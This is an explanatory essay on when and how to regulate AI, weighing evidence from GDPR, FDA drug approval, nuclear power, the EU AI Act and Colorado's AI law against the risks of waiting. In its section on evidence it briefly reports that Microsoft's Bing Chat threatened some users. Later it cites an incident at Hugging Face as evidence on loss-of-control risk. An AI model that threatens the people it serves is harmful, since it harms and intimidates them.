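The number of available apps fell by about a third in 2018, and the rate of new launches fell by 47%. Losing apps that hardly anyone used does little harm. The missing launches could matter more, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches. If developers were good at predicting success, the law would have deterred mostly failures, and the number of hits would have stayed about the same. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would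 eventually lose 32% of the value they got from apps, not counting the value of their extra privacy.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, dispute that the GDPR caused the loss of apps from Google's store. In December 2017 Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps, and in 2018 it began removing outdated ones for the first time in the store's ten-year history. On one day in March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, the store lost 116,654 apps. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store fell by only about a tenth after the law took effect, roughly continuing an earlier decline.

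This criticism badly weakens the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps. It weakens the finding about new launches less, because those fell by about half in Apple's store too. The cause of the fall in Apple's store is uncertain, though, because Apple had started rejecting apps made from templates at around the same time. The most direct evidence is a 2019 survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the law did deprive consumers of some apps, but nobody knows how many.

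The best-known study of investment is by Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*. They compared the change in Europe with the change in the United States over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Europe after − Europe before) − (US after − US before)

European ventures had 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones after GDPR took effect, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for businesses that relied heavily on data and 30.3% for companies up to three years old. The effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six. The final version of the study used data from January 2014 to April 2019.

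A relative fall can mean that America boomed while Europe stood still, although a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. More seriously, the GDPR also applies to foreign companies that serve European customers, so the American "control" group was partly subject to it, as the economist Garrett Johnson (2023) points out in *Economic research on privacy regulation*. Any other shock that hit Europe after May 2018 would also bias the result.

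*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) reduced the second problem by also comparing industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't. A general European slump should hurt both. In the data-heavy industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones still fell by 19.2% in relative terms. This result is narrower than the original 26.1%, but more convincing.

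Wagman had support from Data Catalyst, whose institute promoted the findings in a PR Newswire release as a lesson for American privacy legislation. The institute conceded in the release that the long-run effects were unclear. The funding is a reason to read the study carefully but not to ignore it, since it later passed peer review at *Marketing Science*.

People also use these numbers to explain too much of the gap in venture investment between the EU and the United States. Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. Besides the 26.1% fall in deals, the release reported a 33.8% fall in the average amount raised per deal. Reversing both falls for the whole decade would raise the EU figure to only about 0.4%, leaving most of the gap, which existed before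 the GDPR.

*Innovation and the GDPR*, a review by Martin and von Grafenstein published in February 2026, concluded that the law was significantly reducing innovation in Europe. They had expected to find modest effects at most, and they found serious flaws in some widely discussed studies. The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In surveys by the German digital industry association Bitkom, at least 56% of companies in every year since 2020 blamed the GDPR for an innovation project that had failed or never started. Economists who analysed a separate German survey found no change in total innovation up to 2020, but they found a small shift in its type. Sales of entirely new products fell by 0.9%, while sales of products new only to the company rose by 1.8%.

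For AI, the effect on data and computing may matter most. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than American ones and did 15% less computing in relative terms, according to Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy. Some of this was intended, since the law was partly meant to make organisations keep less personal data.

All these studies are better evidence about broad laws than about early ones. The GDPR replaced a European directive from 1995, so legislators had time to understand the subject before they wrote it. It also covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, from banks to tennis clubs. A law like California's SB 53, which puts most of its duties on a few very large developers, could hardly halve the number of new apps.

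### Benefits that arrive late

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what Americans lost when the government tightened its rules for approving new drugs. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected on safety grounds within a fixed period. A law passed that year required companies to get the agency's approval and prove that the drug worked. Peltzman used earlier trends in the drug market to predict that about 41 new drugs a year would have appeared without the law. The actual average was 16. Even after subtracting what patients saved on useless medicines, he estimated that the law cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on drugs.

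Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and was also falling in countries that hadn't changed their laws. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were lighter. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, a much smaller effect than Peltzman's.

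Defenders of the FDA usually answer with thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Very few were American, because an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug. But Kelsey was using the law as it stood before 1962. Thalidomide therefore supports letting officials block a dangerous product more strongly than it supports requiring proof that a safe product works, which was the main change Peltzman criticised. For AI, an emergency power to halt a dangerous model is closer to the law Kelsey used, while a requirement to show that a model's benefits outweigh its risks is closer to the 1962 law.

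Officials also have a reason to be too slow. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified and can hire lawyers, while people who die waiting for a good drug never learn that it could have saved them. More staff can shorten the wait without lowering the standard for approval. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that patients had lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe.

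Nuclear power is the other standard example. In the 1970s and 1980s the cost of building American reactors rose steeply, partly because regulators ordered changes to plants already under construction. The usual alternative was coal, and Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. If they are right, needless rules that delayed or prevented reactors also led to deaths.

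It is much harder to say how many reactors that was. Utilities also cancelled plants because interest rates were high and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as supervising workers. The cost of the thick building around a reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

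Nuclear accidents are an argument for regulation. A United Nations group estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl could eventually die of it, and the disaster drove hundreds of thousands from their homes. After the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, a commission of the Japanese parliament blamed collusion between the plant's owner and the officials meant to supervise it. Japan then shut down all its reactors. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi concluded that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and that this killed more people than the accident did. Anyone who cares about a technology's benefits therefore has a reason to want competent regulation before an accident, because frightened governments may restrict the technology far more afterwards.

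How well these comparisons fit AI depends largely on the length of the delay. Testing a drug for approval takes years, and patients may have no other treatment in the meantime. A 30-day review of an AI model delays an improvement while the previous model stays on sale. A moratorium would cause a loss much closer to the one Peltzman described, and that loss would grow every month if AI is as useful to medical research as its developers hope.

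### Rules that miss their target

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law with a list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators had to add one after ChatGPT appeared during negotiations. If they had finished two years earlier, Europe would have had an elaborate AI law that largely did not cover the systems people now fear most.

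The Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it left the technical detail to European standards bodies, which missed their deadlines. Several governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules. A company would have had to prove that its hiring software was accurate and robust enough before anyone had settled how to measure that. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November, and it became law in late July 2026, days before the duties were due to apply. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices.

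Civil-society groups saw the delay as a victory for industry lobbying. They have a point, since the standards should be finished and job applicants will now wait another 16 months for protection. But enforcing the duties on time would have meant fining companies for breaking rules that officials couldn't yet explain. Legislators should have made the start date depend on the standards being ready.

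Colorado went further and replaced its law before it took effect. The original AI Act, signed in May 2024, dealt with discrimination by software, not catastrophic risk. Businesses that used "high-risk" systems would have had to assess the systems' impact, run a risk-management programme and tell people when AI helped to make an important decision about them. According to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*, even the governor, Jared Polis, raised concerns that it went too far. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on amendments. In April Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court.

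On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the impact assessments and risk programmes, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026). Businesses must still give notice when software materially influences a decision about such things as someone's job, home, loan or insurance. If the decision goes against the person, the business has 30 days to explain it in plain language. The person can also correct wrong data and ask for a review by someone with authority to overrule the software. A violation can cost up to $20,000, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

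Opponents of early regulation can fairly use this as an example. For two years, employers prepared for duties that never took effect, and nobody in Colorado gained any protection. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) interprets the change more favorably, as a shift in focus from the technology to its outcomes. I find that partly convincing, because the right to an explanation and a human review is probably worth more to a rejected applicant than an assessment in the company's files. But businesses no longer have to look for discrimination in advance, and an applicant can't easily detect it from one rejection.

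The rewritten law isn't lighter for every company. It has no exemption for small businesses, and it removes the legal protection that the old law gave companies that followed recognised standards for managing AI risk. Its future is also uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended because of the xAI case while the attorney general prepared detailed rules for a hearing on 26 October.

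Colorado's long delay before the law applied let legislators correct it before it could do much harm. The delay also gave the companies two years to weaken it. An outsider can't easily tell how much of the final text corrects mistakes and how much gives in to the companies.

### Rules that protect the largest companies

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, doesn't require bribery. Much of the cost of obeying a law is fixed, since a company needs a lawyer and a compliance system whether it has a thousand customers or a billion, so the same law is a far greater burden on a small company.

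A 2021 study funded by the European Commission estimated that a company with no quality control system would spend between €193,000 and €330,000 on setting one up for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year on running it. The higher set-up cost would be 3.3% of a year's revenue for a company with €10 million in sales and 0.003% for one with €10 billion.

Other estimates vary with the assumptions behind them, and often with the interests of whoever paid:

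- The Center for Data Innovation said in 2021 that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It belongs to a think tank that receives money from technology companies. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study objected that the figure treated far too many systems as high-risk and assumed that companies had no quality controls already.
- The Commission said in November 2025 that its whole package of digital simplifications, which included the AI delay, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It was promoting the package at the time, and the figure also covers rules on data and cybersecurity.
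- CCIA's $600 billion, the largest figure in the American debate, is about the federal budget, so it isn't a compliance cost at all. The group's members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

None of these figures covers the frontier AI laws in California and New York, and independent estimates for those are hard to find. As a rough illustration, suppose compliance took ten specialists at $500,000 each and $5 million in outside help. The $10 million total would be 2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and about 0.03% for one with $30 billion.

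There is good evidence that the GDPR favoured large companies. In Johnson's review, smaller firms suffered more, and the market for services that handle data for websites became more concentrated. The regulators didn't intend this. Most of their fines were for €10,000 or less, while the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. Large companies still gained on their rivals because the ordinary work of complying affected competition more than the fines did.

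In October 2025 David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark described his fear of the technology. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from most of its requirements.

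Amodei's reply answers the claim about start-ups fairly well, but companies may stay small to avoid crossing a threshold. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms with 49. A revenue threshold seems unlikely to have this effect here, since no sensible company would turn down hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to save $10 million. A threshold based on computing power or spending is more worrying, because a start-up can reach it before it has any revenue.

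OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which also counts against Sacks. If frontier rules mainly protected incumbents, these companies should have welcomed the bill. He could answer that the rules favour Anthropic, which already does much of what they require and markets itself as the careful company. That may be true, but a rule isn't necessarily bad because it rewards a company for being careful.

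Sacks's argument is much stronger against licences. Regulators deciding what counts as a safe model will need advice, and the obvious source is the few companies that have built one. A newcomer would then have to meet a standard written around its rivals' methods. If the standard required developers to be able to recall their models, those that publish their weights could not meet it, and the law would protect the largest companies even if nobody intended it to.

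### Losing ground to China

In June 2025 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, defended the proposed ban on state AI laws by warning that fifty different sets of rules would have implications for national security. That November Trump wrote that without a single federal standard, China would "easily catch us in the AI race". Both were arguing for federal policy to override state laws, but other politicians use the same argument against AI rules of any kind.

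Chinese AI companies also face regulation, though the argument assumes that it slows only American ones. Since August 2023, developers in China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. These rules are mostly about political censorship and don't show that China takes catastrophic risk seriously. Still, DeepSeek was working under stricter pre-release rules than any in the United States when it released a model that startled American investors in January 2025.

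Chinese developers have complained more about chips. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips and had never been money. If he is right, export policy affects the race far more than a disclosure law does. The Trump administration has not always put the race first in its export policy. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chip, which is much more powerful than those it could sell to China before.

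The size of the American lead helps to show how much delay the United States could accept. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A 30-day review before each release would reduce that lead by about a seventh. The delay would not accumulate if companies kept working on their next models during the review, because each model would still come out only a month later than it otherwise would have.

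Delays to development can accumulate. If all work on the next model stopped during the waiting period that Amodei proposes, three waits of 90 days would add up to nine months, longer than the whole lead over China. The real loss would be smaller because engineers could keep using older tools, but it would grow as companies came to rely more on their newest models for research. A moratorium that China didn't join would eventually erase any lead. So Johnson and Trump have a serious argument against unilateral bans and long pauses, but hardly any against requiring companies to publish a safety plan.

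Some rules could even protect the US lead over China in AI. A law that forced companies to guard their model weights against theft would cost money and might slow their own researchers, but it would probably put China at a disadvantage by making the weights harder to steal.

It is also unclear what winning the race would mean. A few months' lead in chatbots matters commercially, but a government might care more about which systems its armed forces can use reliably, and a faulty model would not help with that. Europe had few large AI developers long before it had an AI Act, though people sometimes cite it as a warning about regulation.

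### How often is the alarm false?

All these complaints reflect a suspicion that regulators often act against dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The agency's first volume, in 2001, had covered only dangers that governments ignored for too long. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake but received none they considered suitable.

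The two researchers therefore searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", followed up references and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, mostly in a handful of books and articles. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had taken mandatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the activity didn't pose that risk.

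Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin and on food irradiation, and the measures against the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States. The evidence on another third, including mobile phones, was still uncertain. In most of the others, either nobody had regulated anything or the rule had reduced one risk while increasing another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms was misplaced and shouldn't stop governments from taking precautions.

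That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because four out of 88 is the share of accusations that held up, not the share of regulations that were mistaken. The list came from critics with their own causes to promote, who may have exaggerated some cases and missed others. To find the true rate of mistakes, a researcher would have to check a random sample of precautionary rules.

The test also makes it hard to show that a regulator was wrong. Scientists can rarely show with high confidence that something is harmless. At the time of the study, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for substances that probably don't cause cancer in people. Many of the uncertain cases could be false alarms, but nobody will ever be able to prove it. A rule can also be far too expensive even when the risk is real. The test would not have counted the New Hampshire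 waste site that annoyed Breyer, because the soil did contain some contamination. It also would not have counted a good drug that reached patients five years late.

The study is still useful evidence against the view that precaution normally leads to needless scares. It searched thoroughly for clear examples, in places where they should have been easy to find, and most of the famous ones did not hold up under examination. The costs in the four genuine cases were mainly economic. The serious exception was in 1976, when a rushed vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came led to some deaths.

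Saccharin is the most instructive of the four for AI. After tests found bladder tumours in rats, the FDA proposed a ban in 1977. The public objected because saccharin was the only low-calorie sweetener on the American market, and Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that the tumours came from a process specific to rats, and the label disappeared in 2000. Saccharin products carried a misleading warning for 23 years but stayed on sale.

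### Labels, audits and bans

As with saccharin, a mistaken duty to disclose leaves the product on sale. A company that publishes a safety plan or reports an incident doesn't have to wait for anyone's permission, so these duties can't hold back a model as the FDA held back drugs, and they give China no time to catch up. They do take money and attention. In the 2019 survey by Janßen and colleagues, 85% of the German developers named administrative burdens as a difficulty in complying with the GDPR. Much of that law consists of process rules, which shows that paperwork can do real damage if everybody has to do it. But the GDPR also limits what companies may do with data, and the studies can't separate the effects of those limits from the effects of the paperwork.

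A yearly audit adds a larger fixed cost, so it needs a threshold that exempts small developers. It causes no delay if companies can release models between audits. If the law forbids a release until an auditor signs off, the audit becomes a form of approval, and a shortage of auditors would delay every release.

Approval requirements and bans cause almost all of the delayed benefits and lost ground abroad. An emergency power to halt a model delays nothing until officials use it, though the possibility may worry investors, who were quick to avoid data-heavy European start-ups while it was unclear how regulators would apply the GDPR. Approval requirements delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, and the length of the delay depends on how many competent reviewers the agency has. They also give the largest companies the best opportunity to shape the standard. A ban avoids that problem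 but gives up all the benefits of whatever it covers while it lasts.

Legislators can get any of these rules wrong, but they will discover some mistakes much sooner than others. If companies have to report incidents and the reports turn out to be trivial, Congress can see that and narrow the law. But if no disaster follows a ban, its supporters will say it worked, its opponents will say there was never any danger, and there will be no model to test to find out who is right.

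## Is it better to act now or wait for more research?

A legislator who has seen early rules go wrong may decide to wait until researchers understand AI better. Waiting makes sense if the research will arrive soon and she can still prevent the harm when it does. Otherwise, her law may be well informed but too late to help.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply but doesn't know what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. A law to reduce dust would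 not have addressed exhaust fumes or the growth of suburbs where people need a car.

The early internet shows how hard it can be to correct a problem late. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recount that its designers built it for a small community of users who trusted one another, and that researchers were writing about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of those machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. By 2002 so many companies and users relied on the network that it was too late to secure its foundations.

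This doesn't show that Congress could have written a good internet security law in 1976. Hardly anyone then expected shops and hospitals to go online, and strict rules designed for a few laboratories might have kept everybody else out.

Waiting to see what goes wrong is riskier with AI models whose weights are public, because nobody can recall them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, although customers who rely on it will complain.

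### Precaution and option value

The precautionary principle is one response to this kind of uncertainty. Under the mild version that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever introduces the technology, so an AI developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

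Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks too. Suppose a model might help somebody cause an epidemic but might also help researchers find a cancer drug. A government can't prove that either releasing or blocking the model is harmless.

The opposite default is "permissionless innovation". Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, attribute it to libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer, who want the government to enforce existing laws and help the industry agree on voluntary standards. This works well when courts can compensate victims afterwards, but it offers little protection against irreparable harm.

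Option value is a more useful idea because it lets us compare acting now with waiting. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness. If the owner builds on it, she can't get the wilderness back, but if she waits, she can still build next year. When she expects to learn more about what the land is worth, the freedom to decide later has a value of its own, even if she doesn't mind taking risks.

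Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. It is a reason to delay releasing a model, but also to delay passing a law, because agencies and compliance departments rarely disappear once they exist. Option value favours whichever step is easier to reverse, and it is greatest when someone is about to learn something that bears on the decision.

### How much evidence is enough?

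In the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen other academics call for stronger evidence when a policy would commit a government to more. They propose four milestones. Researchers and officials would list the ways AI could cause harm, study the marginal risk of each, list the possible policies, and then draw up a blueprint matching policies to circumstances. Marginal risk is the danger that AI adds to what people could already do, for instance with a search engine.

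The best argument for this standard is that a rule against a danger that AI doesn't increase has drawbacks and no benefits. If a model gives only advice about poisons that is available in any library, restricting it protects nobody. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep the existing law until the marginal risks are clear. Governor Newsom also demanded empirical evidence when he vetoed California's SB 1047.

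Casper and colleagues reply that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules now. They compare this to food regulation, where a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Officials who aren't sure that an ingredient is harmful may reasonably hold off on a ban, but their uncertainty is no reason to let manufacturers keep the ingredients secret.

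They also doubt that the missing evidence will appear on its own. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on the cause. Legal guides advise companies not to write down dangers in their products, because an opposing lawyer could show the document to a jury. A government that waits for evidence may therefore be waiting for records that companies have good reason not to create.

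A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those flights were one reason engineers neglected the warnings. If the worst AI failures are rare and sudden, the evidence will look reassuring until one happens.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen measures that would produce evidence, such as registering frontier models, requiring risk assessments and incident reports, and protecting whistleblowers. By its count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of the fifteen fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute. None of the seven jurisdictions it covers let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. The paper favours this measure because a company that took fewer precautions than its rivals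 would then risk losing in court.

Their comparison with tobacco and climate change is unfair. They print a 1965 statement defending tobacco and a 1990 statement opposing action on climate change beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The three are strikingly similar, but people also ask for more evidence when the evidence really is weak, as it was against saccharin. Their complaint that the four milestones are vague is much stronger. A database of AI risks already existed when the 2024 article appeared, and it is hard to say why that didn't meet the first milestone. With milestones this vague, an opponent of regulation could always claim that the research wasn't finished.

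One objection to their own proposal is the burden it would impose. They answer that process rules are usually much lighter than substantive ones, and that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. But that doesn't help a smaller company that has made no such promise, and Europe's privacy law shows how the paperwork adds up when rules apply to everybody.

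Critics also fear that disclosure will lead to control. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded people, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information. This is mostly right, but people don't always respond to information sensibly. Fifty reports of trivial incidents could produce a frightening headline and a bad law, much as Kuran and Sunstein's theory of cascades would predict.

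Requiring companies to document risks can also produce worthless documents, because companies may write the assessments for their lawyers and soften every awkward finding. The proposal addresses this by giving regulators the full text and the public an edited version, so that somebody can challenge an evasive report, but this helps only if the readers understand the technology.

The hardest objection to process rules is that most of them don't stop anything. If the first clear sign of danger is a catastrophe, good records will only help explain it afterwards. Neither side specifies what evidence would be enough to justify halting a model, so two people could agree with everything in both papers and still disagree about whether to halt a particular model.

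### California's middle course

After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, to advise him on governing AI. Their report appeared in June 2025. Bommasani was one of its two lead writers, and five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article, including Li, worked on it. But the report's position was close to that of the article's critics.

Bommasani and colleagues address the "evidence dilemma", the International AI Safety Report's name for the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting until it may be too late. They propose counting more things as evidence, including history, simulations and theory. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous harm.

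The report's best example is the oil industry. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. A government that insisted on observed damage before acting would have ignored the best evidence available, some of which outsiders couldn't see. The report therefore recommends "trust but verify". Developers would disclose how they test and secure their models, and the law would protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators. Officials would collect reports of harm and adjust the thresholds that determine which companies a rule covers.

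The choice of cases favours early action, because tobacco, oil and insecure networks all turned out to be real problems. The swine flu scare of 1976 would have supported a different lesson. Bommasani and colleagues say that AI companies needn't behave as tobacco companies did. They take no position on any particular bill, and they don't say what finding would justify stopping a model. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, doesn't require an outside audit, so it relies more on trust than on verification.

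Events over the following year gave some support to each side. In June 2025, some experts thought dangers such as loss of control were decades away, while others thought large-scale harm could come within months. Waiting did produce some evidence on that question, from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But that evidence came from an accident, and much of what the public knows about it comes from investigators OpenAI chose to invite.

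### A two-year example

A small calculation shows what the best time to regulate depends on. Suppose a new type of AI system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody regulates it, it will do 200 units of harm over two years, with a share *r* of that harm in the first year. A rule prevents all the harm but imposes a burden of 5 units a year. There is a 50% chance that research will have settled whether the system is dangerous by the end of the first year.

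If the legislature waits, the expected harm in the first year is 0.1 × 200 × *r*, or 20*r*. In the second year it needs the rule if research has confirmed the danger (probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05) or has settled nothing (0.5). Regulating without an answer is worthwhile here, because the rule costs 5 and the expected harm in the second year is at least 12 for the values of *r* used below. The second year therefore costs 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 on average. A revisable rule costs 5 in the first year and the same 2.75 in the second, because the legislature drops it if research shows that the system is safe. A permanent rule costs 5 in both years:

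waiting = 20*r* + 2.75
revisable rule = 5 + 2.75 = 7.75
permanent rule = 5 + 5 = 10

| Share of harm in year one (*r*) | Waiting | Revisable rule | Permanent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **6.75** | 7.75 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 8.75 | **7.75** | 10 |
| 0.4 | 10.75 | **7.75** | 10 |

Waiting is the best option when the share of harm that comes early is 0.2. At 0.3, the revisable rule is best, though waiting still beats a permanent rule. At 0.4, even the permanent rule is better than waiting. The chance of danger is 10% in every row, so two legislators who agree on how dangerous AI is could both be right to want different timing if they expect the harm to arrive at different speeds.

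The rule may also affect how much people learn. If it requires incident reports and gives researchers access to the system, the chance of an answer might rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The revisable rule would then cost 6.4, which is less than the cost of waiting even when *r* is 0.2. If the rule kept researchers from studying new models, as Nora Belrose feared a pause would, the chance might fall to 0.2. The rule would then cost 9.1, and waiting would be better when *r* is 0.3.

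The same arithmetic gives a rough test of the argument for process rules. Suppose a reporting duty costs 1 unit and prevents no harm but raises the chance of an answer to 0.8. Waiting with this duty costs 20*r* + 2.4, slightly less than waiting without it, whatever the value of *r*. So Casper and colleagues are right if the duty costs little and is informative. If it cost more than 1.35 units, it wouldn't be worth having. When *r* is 0.3, waiting with the duty costs 8.4, more than the 7.75 for a rule that prevents the harm, so a reporting duty alone is a poor choice when much of the harm is close.

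The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out a great deal:

- Real rules don't prevent all the harm. If this one prevented half of it, acting in the first year would pay only once *r* reached 0.5.
- Harm in the first year would probably reveal the danger, which makes waiting a little better than it looks here.
- The calculation treats a 10% chance of losing 200 as no worse than a certain loss of 20. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, especially if the loss included human lives.
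- Legislatures don't repeal a rule the moment research shows that it is unnecessary.

### How the published models treat learning

Economists have built much more careful models of the same choice. They differ mainly in how society learns about the danger.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster", and some of the sectors that have switched by then can't go back. A planner learns about this risk by letting time pass, and should move a sector to the new technology only when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it.

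In their numerical example the chance of a disaster is 20% at the start. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so each quiet year is mildly good news. The probability of a future disaster after *t* years without one is:

0.2e^(−0.05*t*) ÷ (0.2e^(−0.05*t*) + 0.8)

That gives about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Half the sectors that have adopted the technology can't reverse the decision, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

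In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth means a bigger disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be small compared with the benefits. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator can improve on this by letting companies in low-damage sectors choose freely and keeping the technology out of high-damage sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

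The paper offers the 40 years only as an illustration. A bigger problem is that the planner learns at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. She also knows how soon a disaster would become apparent. With AI nobody knows that, and each year's models are more capable than the last, so a year without a disaster from weak models is poor evidence that strong ones are safe.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by waiting and by scaling it up. Scaling up is risky because nobody can reverse it, while waiting delays the benefits. A company controls the pace. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned.

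They compare policies by how each would turn out if the company's knowledge and motives were as bad as possible for society. An adaptive speed limit does best on this test. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period, charges it nothing below the cap, and adjusts the cap as her own information changes. She sets the cap at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself. A company that stays below the cap is probably worried about something or wants to keep the option of stopping. Society should welcome that caution, because the company is keener to scale up than society is.

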